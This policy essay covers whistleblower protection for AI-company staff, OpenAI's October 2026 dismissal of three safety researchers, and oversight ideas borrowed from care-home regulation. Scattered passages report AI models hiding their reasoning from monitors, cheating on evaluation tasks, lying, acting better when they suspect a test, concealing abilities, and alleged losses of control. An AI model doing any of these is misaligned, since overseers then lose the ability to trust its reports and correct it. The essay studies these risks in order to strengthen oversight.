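The European Commission opened an online reporting tool for its AI Office on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously, in any official EU language. They can read updates and answer the Office's questions through an encrypted inbox without revealing who they are. This makes the tool much more useful than an anonymous letter, because investigators can ask which server or document to look for. A report can still identify its author if it contains information that only a few people knew.

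The tool opened more than eight months before the directive covered the AI Act. During that period, people had legal protection only if their report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

Staff in the United States can also use the tool to report breaches of EU rules to the AI Office. It is technically safe, but they have little legal protection if their employer identifies them. European employment law will rarely help someone dismissed in California by a Californian company, and SB 53 probably doesn't protect reports to the AI Office, because it is not a "federal authority" in the American sense.

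### The United Kingdom

British law protects workers who make a report if they reasonably believe it is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety, among other things. The danger need not be unlawful. The definition of "worker" includes many contractors, and a contract cannot validly prevent a protected report. Compensation for a successful claim has no upper limit.

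A worker can report to the employer or to a "prescribed person", an official body on a government list, if the matter falls within that body's responsibilities. The list includes the Information Commissioner for data protection and the Health and Safety Executive for workplace safety. As of 2025, it had no body responsible for frontier AI safety in general, and it did not include the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. An employee at a London laboratory who thinks a model could help someone make a virus can tell her employer, but has no obvious outside authority to tell on the same terms. Adding the Institute to the list would give her one, but the Institute would need a process for handling reports, and it has no power to punish a developer.

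### American federal law

Federal securities law already protects some AI staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It also entitles them to 10% to 30% of the money collected if their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency about possible violations, and the SEC has enforced this rule against private companies as well as publicly traded ones.

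Securities whistleblower laws are meant to protect investors, so they help with AI safety only when a company has misled its investors. For example, an employee may have a case if a listed developer tells shareholders that it tests every model for biological risks when it doesn't, but probably not if the developer openly admits that it does no such tests.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill much of this gap. Republican Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety (Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). They could report to Congress,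 the Justice Department or their supervisor, and could win reinstatement and double back pay (LegisLetter's *S. 1792*).

Grassley argues that the bill is needed because AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages people from speaking up. Twenty-two groups wrote in support to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

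The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so a member could easily reintroduce it, but it would have to start again in committee.

The FRONTIER Act could replace the state frontier AI laws with federal rules. If Congress displaced SB 53's whistleblower clauses without passing an equivalent, risk staff in California would lose their right to report catastrophic dangers that break no law.

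### Who falls through the gaps

The table applies each law to four hypothetical people to show where the laws differ. A freelance engineer, a researcher who makes models faster and an outside evaluator employed by a nonprofit all discover that a developer skipped a test its framework promised. The fourth person, an employee of the developer, learns that a powerful agent runs every weekend without monitoring, which no law or company promise forbids. The table assumes that each person can invoke the law in question and reports to a suitable authority. In the first three columns, it also assumes that skipping the test counts as a breach under that law.

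| Law | Freelance engineer | Researcher outside the risk team | Outside evaluator | Employee reporting a lawful danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, unless she legally counts as an employee | Yes, under the older general law | No protection against the developer | Only if he is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Only if she is not truly independent of the company | Yes | Perhaps against her own employer, not the developer | Yes, if substantial and specific |
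| New York | Yes | Yes | Probably not against the developer | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the nonprofit is a contractor or supplier | Only if the practice defeats the purpose of the AI Act |
| UK | Usually | Yes | Probably not against the developer | Yes, if it endangers health or safety, but no AI regulator is on the list |
| US securities law | Unclear | Only if the company misled investors | Unclear | Only if the company misled investors |
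| Federal AI bill, not yet law | Yes | Yes | Unclear unless she is personally a contractor | Yes, if the company failed to respond to a specific danger |

Freelance engineers are unprotected in California because legislators chose to exclude them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to SB 53 before it passed. Illinois's law excludes contractors only if they are free from the company's control, work outside its usual business or premises, and have an independent trade of their own. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* calls this three-part test stringent. Someone who works at a developer's office under its managers' direction would probably count as an employee.

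Outside evaluators are harder to protect by amending a definition, because American whistleblower laws mostly deal with harm to a person's employment. A developer can't dismiss an evaluator it doesn't employ, but it can end her organisation's access to the model or decline to renew the agreement. SB 53's ban on gagging contracts also protects only covered employees, so a developer can still negotiate strict confidentiality terms with an evaluator. Legislators could bar developers from ending an assessment because an evaluator reported a danger to a public authority, and void any contract term that forbids such reports.

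Dangers that break no law matter especially in AI because few laws govern it. In a June 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. California protects employees who report such risks only if they work on risk teams. That may well exclude the employee who knows about the unmonitored weekends, who could be an engineer who maintains the servers.

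### Secrets, security and mistaken reports

Employers have good reason to worry that, under these laws, an employee could reveal a training method worth billions of dollars or describe a security weakness that a thief could use to steal a model. The main safeguard in the American laws is that they protect only reports to a short list of recipients. In California, officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on.

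The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not mention dangers that break no law. SB 53 stops a developer from enforcing a contract against a covered employee who reports such a danger to the right person, but the employee should still get legal advice before handing over technical documents. The EU's directive makes it lawful for a whistleblower to disclose a trade secret if they meet its conditions and reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach.

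Employees can usually report a weakness without handing over the means to exploit it. An employee doesn't need to copy a model's weights to tell the attorney general that too many people have access to them. The EU's directive does not excuse someone who commits a separate crime, such as hacking, to obtain evidence, and it does not change rules on classified information. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. This exception could affect staff who work on military or intelligence projects, since such contracts may restrict what they can tell a state official.

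A mistaken report can also hurt a company, for example by starting an investigation that delays a release. The statutes still protect the employee if the mistake is honest. New York's law prohibits retaliation against employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation, even if none occurred, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site. If the law protected only accurate reports, few employees would report anything before an investigation confirmed their suspicions, and they usually lack the access to carry one out. People who knowingly make false reports are not protected, and the EU's directive requires governments to penalise them.

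Employers may also fear that an employee about to be dismissed for poor work will file a report to keep her job. California's burden of proof makes this a real risk, because the company would need clear and convincing evidence of its reasons for dismissing her. But a company with performance reviews from before the report should be able to provide that. SB 53 also lets a company discipline or dismiss a covered employee for unrelated conduct while a temporary court order is in force. According to *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois act, so they evidently did not see its whistleblower duties as enough reason to oppose it.

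## What has happened to AI staff who raised concerns

Most of the best-documented disputes between frontier developers and their safety staff have been at OpenAI. Journalists watch OpenAI closely, so this does not show that it treats staff worse than its rivals do. Staff at other developers may have left quietly or signed agreements that nobody outside has seen.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A spokesperson said in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May.

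In July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the federal securities regulator, the SEC, that other terms were illegal. In a seven-page letter, they alleged that OpenAI's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements could penalise people for going to federal regulators, according to NM Political Report's *Luján, others, request info on OpenAI allegations*. Finansavisen's *Varsku fra AI-ansatte* (2024) reported that they also alleged staff had to waive their right to federal whistleblower awards. Such a waiver would remove a strong incentive to come forward.

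OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protects the right to raise issues with any government agency. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked for the agreements in July, but his spokesperson said at the start of August that OpenAI had not yet provided them. The SEC declined to say whether it had received a complaint. By then, OpenAI had already changed its exit terms because of bad publicity, not because of a ruling on whether the old terms were lawful.

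### The "Right to Warn" letter

The signatories of the June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, were seven former and four current OpenAI employees, and one former and one current employee of Google DeepMind. Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, lists their four requests. They wanted AI companies to:

1. stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid former employees to criticise them
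2. create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators
3. support a culture of open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
4. not retaliate against people who go public after the official channels have failed them.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. That is a fair complaint for readers who want to know how dangerous the company's models are, but the letter was about procedure, and a signatory who gave details might have broken the agreements it criticised.

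OpenAI says it has met the first request, at least for its own staff. California law now meets part of the second by requiring large developers to run an anonymous channel and tell their directors what is reported through it. The fourth has made less progress, because California's AI law does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. The third request does not define where criticism ends and trade secrets begin, which became the central question at OpenAI two years later.

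### Published policies

Outsiders can judge an internal channel only if the company publishes its rules. They need to know whether a report can stay anonymous, who investigates it and whether the board hears about it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, has campaigned for other developers to publish theirs. California later required an anonymous channel, which may have improved the policies, but the law does not make companies publish them.

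A good policy on anonymous reports would also have done little for the people in the best-known disputes, because they raised their concerns openly.

### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He claims the leak allegation was a pretext and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board, a claim thezvi finds credible.

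In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had committed sex discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination.

In both cases, an employee raised a concern, and the company then dismissed them, citing an unrelated reason. A company would cite such a reason whether it was real or a pretext. Repeated cases make people more suspicious, but a large company that encourages criticism will sometimes dismiss a critic for good reasons.

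### The dismissals of October 2026

The latest dispute began with a concern about developers' ability to read models' reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers relied on it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. When a model does more of its reasoning internally, developers have less of it to read.

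Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper, written with Jasmine Wang and others, arguing that developers should preserve this ability to monitor models. All three later worked on safety at OpenAI. In August 2026, Balesni and colleagues there proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. Their proposal resembled an earlier draft by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research.

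On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", but within weeks the company opened an inquiry into the leak. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

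OpenAI's security team called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats were set to delete messages after a fixed time. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October.

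Each of them later described the reason OpenAI had given. The table combines their accounts with what OpenAI told the Journal and NPR, whose report KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Researcher | Role | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR; use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but the use of Signal was not the only reason |
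| Balesni | Worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on keeping models' reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed company secrets and had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

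All three deny that they ever shared confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies leaking any to The Information.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter, which, according to Financial Express, they had addressed to board members and three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies. The letter described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and said OpenAI had been developing its internal policies as events unfolded. Korbak had believed he was acting within those policies.

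The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside ones. It also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". It said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it also alleged a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. It told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI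 over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but it did not disclose the specific reasons.

A research leader at OpenAI also wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. The researchers' most specific fear was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened. METR was among the four assessors that signed agreements in November.

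### What remains unverified

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say who leaked the information about Astra, which rules the three allegedly broke, or whether any of them passed a secret to Greenblatt. The public has not seen the company's evidence, and the researchers say they received no written explanation.

Some of the circumstances support OpenAI. The company had a reason to investigate, because the press had published what looked like confidential information about its newest model. It was also on guard against spying. A few weeks before the dismissals, a Saudi national was arrested after an alleged attempt to bug its meeting rooms, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI questioned other people besides the three. thezvi also acknowledges that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to publish accusations against former staff.

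Other circumstances support the researchers. All three had publicly criticised the speed or safety of AI development, and Korbak had spent months warning colleagues that they were losing the ability to monitor AI agents. He had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI's explanation for Wang's dismissal is hard to follow, because the company says the access she was told about was not the problem.

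A less sinister possible explanation is that frightened managers sincerely mistook ordinary contact with outsiders for a leak. In that case, OpenAI's account of its motives and the researchers' account of their conduct would both be true. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said part of him wished the episode were "just a badly executed investigation", mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

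### When talking to an evaluator is both the job and the breach

The two sides could see the same conversation differently because of Greenblatt's position. METR had hired him as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak had to talk to him. He was also an outside campaigner against opaque model designs, and OpenAI's investigators came to suspect him of leaking one. A message from Korbak to Greenblatt in August might have been a normal part of the audit, an unauthorised disclosure, or both.

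A written rule about what staff could share would have helped. In October Anthropic gave METR's staff what it called "employee-like access". It said its own employees should share information with METR except in certain categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. Under a rule like this, sharing is the default, and an employee accused of a breach can ask which category the information belonged to.

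But Anthropic's exception covers the subject that worried Balesni and Korbak. An employee who thinks a new architecture will make a model impossible to monitor could not discuss that with METR, though they could discuss almost anything else. The rule also needs to name someone outside the company who is allowed to hear about restricted subjects, such as one evaluator with special clearance or a public official.

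Developers should also provide an approved messaging system that keeps copies. Disappearing messages protect secrets from thieves, but they destroy evidence that might have cleared the three or confirmed OpenAI's suspicions. But if the developer keeps the only archive, its managers can read what staff tell auditors. An independent custodian could hold the archive instead and open it only for a formal investigation.

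Even with a clear rule, somebody has to decide whether an employee broke it. OpenAI investigated the suspected leak, judged the evidence and dismissed the researchers itself. An outside lawyer or retired judge, acceptable to both sides, could examine the evidence in private and publish only the conclusions. The investigator would need to answer these questions:

- What did each person share, and did it include a secret?
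- Had a manager approved the contact?
- Had other employees done the same and kept their jobs?

The last question is the best test of whether OpenAI used a pretext. OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. If some of them also used Signal without approval and weren't punished, the company would need to explain why it treated these three differently.

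### Legal and political routes

A court could also force OpenAI to explain itself. Korbak might argue that his warnings to superiors about monitoring were protected reports under California's SB 53. He would first have to show that he was a "covered employee" and that his warnings met the law's test for a catastrophic danger. If he then linked the warnings to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce its evidence against him. The law does not protect reports to outside evaluators, so his conversations with METR would not help him. No lawsuit by any of the three appears in press coverage of the dispute through October.

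California's November suit against OpenAI is unlikely to settle the matter, because the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on laws about a company's conduct towards the public. It quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", though. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, investigators need insiders who are willing to talk even more.

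After the first news of the dismissals, Representative Greg Casar said it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Altman is not required to do either, but Democrats will control House committees from January 2027, and a committee can subpoena documents and witnesses.

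### Outside help and willingness to report

Staff considering reporting a concern can get advice outside the company. The Government Accountability Project represents whistleblowers in many industries, and the National Whistleblower Center helps them find lawyers. Both have endorsed the federal AI whistleblower bill, according to Legal 500. The AI Whistleblower Initiative lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential details. An engineer can check whether a practice is as dangerous as it looks before she risks her job by reporting it.

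There is little evidence on how many AI staff would report a problem. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. Wang, a signatory, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of everyone working at frontier developers. Signing a letter with so many colleagues is much safer than reporting one's own manager, so far fewer people may be willing to do that. But some people who would not sign a political statement might still report a skipped safety test.

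Most of the evidence that the October dismissals frightened people comes from the three researchers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it publicly. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff, run by an outside body and repeated each year, could show whether he is right.

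## What carries over from residential care to AI developers

Care law requires homes to let outsiders in and answer complaints, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to do either. The table pairs each care rule with the closest existing arrangement for AI.

| Function | Care rule | Nearest AI arrangement | Missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A home in England cannot open without CQC's approval | New York and Illinois make large developers file a disclosure statement | Power to refuse a developer or set conditions |
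| Accreditation | Medicaid pays for youth psychiatric care only in accredited facilities | California will recognise qualified auditors who apply | A safety standard for developers, and money that depends on meeting it |
| Unannounced visits | CQC's inspectors may enter a home and interview people privately | The EU's AI Office may enter some developers' premises | Any such right under the American state laws |
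| Independent visitor | A visitor goes to each English children's home every month and reports to Ofsted | Six METR staff work inside Anthropic; OpenAI has agreements with four assessors | A legal duty to have a visitor, and a copy of each report for a public authority |
| Incident notice | Homes report serious injuries and alleged abuse to the regulator, and tell the resident about serious incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to state offices | Near misses, and notice to the victim |
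| Ombudsman | An independent office investigates a resident's complaint and recommends a remedy | None; regulators may act on a complaint if they choose | The whole office |
| Whistleblower route | Australia protects staff, residents, relatives and volunteers | California protects risk staff who report catastrophic dangers | Protection for contractors and outside evaluators |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, found that work on domestic AI safety rules frequently draws on nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. Brundage and colleagues took lessons from six fields, including food safety and financial auditing. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with residential care, so the argument below is based on the two sets of rules, and no study has tested it.

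Registration could carry over unchanged if its conditions are things an official can check, such as secure test environments. The authority would also need standards to apply, but the American state laws largely let each developer write its own. The King's Fund (2025) reviewed evidence on care regulation and found that clear standards can improve quality before a regulator takes any action, but only if they are set high and come with relevant detail.

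Accreditation also carries over. It matters to youth facilities because Medicaid funding depends on it, and governments could attach the same condition to their own spending on AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public procurement, especially for health and defence. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certification would help companies in court. LawAI would rather make developers buy liability insurance than let them choose and pay their certifiers. Residential care offers no solution to this conflict of interest, because accredited facilities pay their accreditors too.

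### Harm to people with no link to the company

A complaint about a care home names a resident, a place and usually a date, so the ombudsman can ask for the file and talk to the night staff. But a third party harmed by an AI agent may not know which developer to blame.

If a user has lost an account or paid for something that never worked, an ombudsman could operate much as it does in residential care. The design has to change to cover people who aren't users. Anyone harmed should be able to complain, and a hospital or charity should be able to do so on behalf of many people at once. The developer would also have to tell victims what its model did, as a care home must under the duty of candour. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registering and identifying autonomous agents as well as models. If agents carried identification, a victim could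 at least find out whom to complain about.

An ombudsman can't help with a catastrophe that has not happened, because nobody yet has an injustice to remedy. Care law can't rely on complaints alone either, because it has to protect people who will never complain, such as small children and residents with advanced dementia. Under the UN guidelines, a monitor should therefore investigate whether or not anyone has complained. An AI monitor could start with the warnings a company already has. Brundage and colleagues list user complaints, vulnerability reports and letters from outside researchers among the records that a developer might show an auditor. CQC can already demand a summary of a home's complaints, and a similar rule for developers would be a very small burden.

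### Seeing neglect and sampling behaviour

A care home visitor who finds a resident in a wet bed at noon can recognise neglect without statistics. AI evaluators, by contrast, have to draw conclusions from a sample of a model's behaviour, and those conclusions can depend on how they interpret it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

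Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, investigated what helps an auditor most. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into the model under test, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The most useful resource depended on the task:

- **Fairness.** To estimate how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than a view of the model's internals.
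- **Manipulation.** To catch a developer passing off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another, seeing inside the model was decisive.
- **Lies.** To detect lies by four large language models, the first layer of internal access was crucial, and the other resources helped modestly. On kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on, more access did not always help, but a larger auditor did.

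The first two experiments used thousands of small models built for the purpose, and all the auditors learned from examples with known answers, which real evaluators often lack. Still, the results suggest that copying a right of entry from care law would not be enough. The law would also have to guarantee that the visitor gets data and computing power, in amounts that depend on the question being investigated.

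Care inspectors can miss neglect, as Winterbourne View showed, and AI evaluators can miss problems because models may behave better when they suspect a test. Care regulators deal with this by visiting without notice, but an unannounced visit to an AI company's office would show an evaluator little about how its models behave.

An unannounced request for records would be more useful than a surprise visit. The evaluator could pick a random hour from the previous night and require the developer to hand over records of everything its agents did in that hour. The request should cover models in training and in internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

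### Too few companies to compare

England has thousands of care homes, so an experienced inspector knows what an ordinary one looks like. ITPro reported that California alleges about 80 losses of control at OpenAI. Without a comparable count from every other developer, nobody can tell whether OpenAI has had unusually many or has just recorded them unusually well.

Ratings like those used in residential care would not work for AI developers. If an authority ranked five companies with different products, the order would mostly reflect its choice of criteria. The authority could instead ask them all one narrow question at the same time, such as whether agents can reach the open internet from a test environment, and ask it again a year later. It could then measure each company's progress against that company's earlier answer.

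Close attention to each company is also practical because there are so few. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. A team of 20 for each of six AI developers would need 120 people, more than twice METR's staff but small for a government agency.

An inspection team that spends years with one company may come to share its outlook. An AI specialist also has more to lose by annoying a developer than a care inspector does by annoying one of hundreds of homes, because each developer is a large share of the field's possible employers. Bank supervisors can limit these pressures by rotating staff between banks and making them wait before they take a job at one. AI inspectors would need both rules. With six developers, though, rotation would soon return inspectors to companies they had already inspected, so a second agency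 should occasionally repeat their work.

### Stopping a model

Regulators hesitate to close a care home because frail people then have to move. If an authority stops an AI model before launch, the developer loses money and customers have to wait, but nobody loses a service they rely on. Stopping the model is much more disruptive once hospitals and banks have built on it. A stop also helps the developer's rivals, some of them foreign, so a government may oppose it for reasons that never arise with a care home.

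The milder sanctions carry over well. CQC can bar a home from taking new residents until it hires enough staff. An AI authority could bar a developer from signing up new customers, or from running agents with internet access, until it fixes a specific fault. If other developers have the same fault, the authority should impose the same condition on them so that they don't gain an advantage through luck alone.

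Emergency closure needs more changes to work for AI developers. In England a single magistrate can close a home at once, but a national authority should make a decision that affects national security and millions of customers, and a court should be able to review it quickly. Developers could also have to keep an older model ready for customers to switch to.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Care records are confidential to protect the resident, so the resident can consent to an outsider reading them. An AI developer's trade secrets belong to the company under examination, which can use secrecy to hide a fault. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous to publish no matter who owns them or who consents.

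The rule of consent therefore carries over only to personal information, such as users' conversations with a chatbot. For trade secrets and hazardous knowledge, the law should set separate rules for what an evaluator may see and what the public may read. Anthropic's terms for METR, reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, partly make this separation. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what was removed.

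But METR still can't examine the models' architecture, even in confidence. Most other evaluators will get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

Letting the public dispute redactions is useful, but someone other than the developer should settle the disputes. A retired judge could decide whether a passage contains a trade secret. Disputes over hazardous knowledge need a government specialist who understands the weapon in question.

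### Audits that go out of date

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. Less than ten weeks later, the press was reporting on OpenAI's newer model, Astra. An annual audit could easily miss the entire period when a model is the company's best. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

Annual inspections would therefore need extra checks after releases and incidents, but the monthly visits that children's homes receive could carry over unchanged. Someone making monthly visits to OpenAI would have been there at least twice between that evaluation and the first reports about Astra.

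### What finance, aviation and nuclear power supply

Financial auditors follow detailed rules about evidence, and inspectors check their work. Residential care has little comparable. Brundage and colleagues also admire the principle that an auditor's duty to investors and the public comes before its duty to the client. But they note that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. The public tends to think an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. AI audits could easily create the same misunderstanding.

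Banks also have resident examiners, and Anthropic compared METR's staff to them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison makes the arrangement sound better than it is, because bank examiners work for the state, while METR is there by invitation. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills suggests that government supervision might be the best way to manage the risks without stifling innovation. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervisors as officials who have powers to gather information and wide discretion over how to use those powers.

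Supervisors can still fail to get the problems they find fixed in time. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) examines supervision after the 2023 closures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three of the four largest bank failures in American history. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had noticed weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but had not made the bank fix them in time. Resident examiners would solve the problem of access to AI developers, but they would need deadlines for acting on what they learned.

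Aviation is strongest on incident reporting. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites rules that require reports and let organisations and authorities share them. Airlines can then learn from each other's near misses, whereas American state AI laws leave out most near misses. Aviation authorities also approve new designs in advance. Anthropic proposed a testing regime of this kind in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

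Deciding what such a regime should test would be hard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* observes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. In comments on a separate proposal from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology found that policymakers would still have to build much of what the regime needs, including measurement methods and institutions to carry out the assessments.

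Aviation also had the most visible failure of self-checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, relying on employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Outside evaluators who want AI developers to invite them back face a milder form of this pressure.

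Nuclear regulators put the burden of proof on the operator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a proposal to make AI developers demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. English care providers also have to satisfy the regulator before they open, but they don't have to calculate the probability of a death. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged because they understand many of the ways reactors fail, but nobody can yet make such an estimate for a model deceiving its developer. Legislators could therefore put the burden of proof on AI developers now, but would have to express most of it as required precautions instead of probabilities.

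### What care adds

None of these industries routinely sends an independent person to ask the people at risk how they are being treated. Bank customers in some countries have an ombudsman and airline passengers can complain, but they have to start the process themselves. The visitor to a children's home talks to the children every month, in private if they agree, because a child may not know there is anything to complain about.

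An AI developer has no residents, so its visitor would have to look for the people who know about a problem or have suffered from it. On each visit, the visitor could:

- talk privately to any employee or contractor who is willing
- read the complaints and flaw reports that arrived that month, and phone some of the people who sent them
- ask the embedded evaluators what they requested and did not get
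- send the same report to the company and a public authority.

Winterbourne View suggests that the phone calls may be the most valuable part. An intelligent visitor with no training in machine learning could discover that nobody had answered a researcher's warning, or that engineers had switched off a monitoring system to meet a deadline. Such visitors are also much easier to find than AI auditors, though it would still take a technical team to discover that a model was hiding its abilities.

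The English practice of letting homes choose their own visitors should not carry over to AI developers. New York could instead have DIGIT appoint a visitor for each registered developer and pay them from the charge it already levies on those companies. Giving visitors the right to enter would require a new law.
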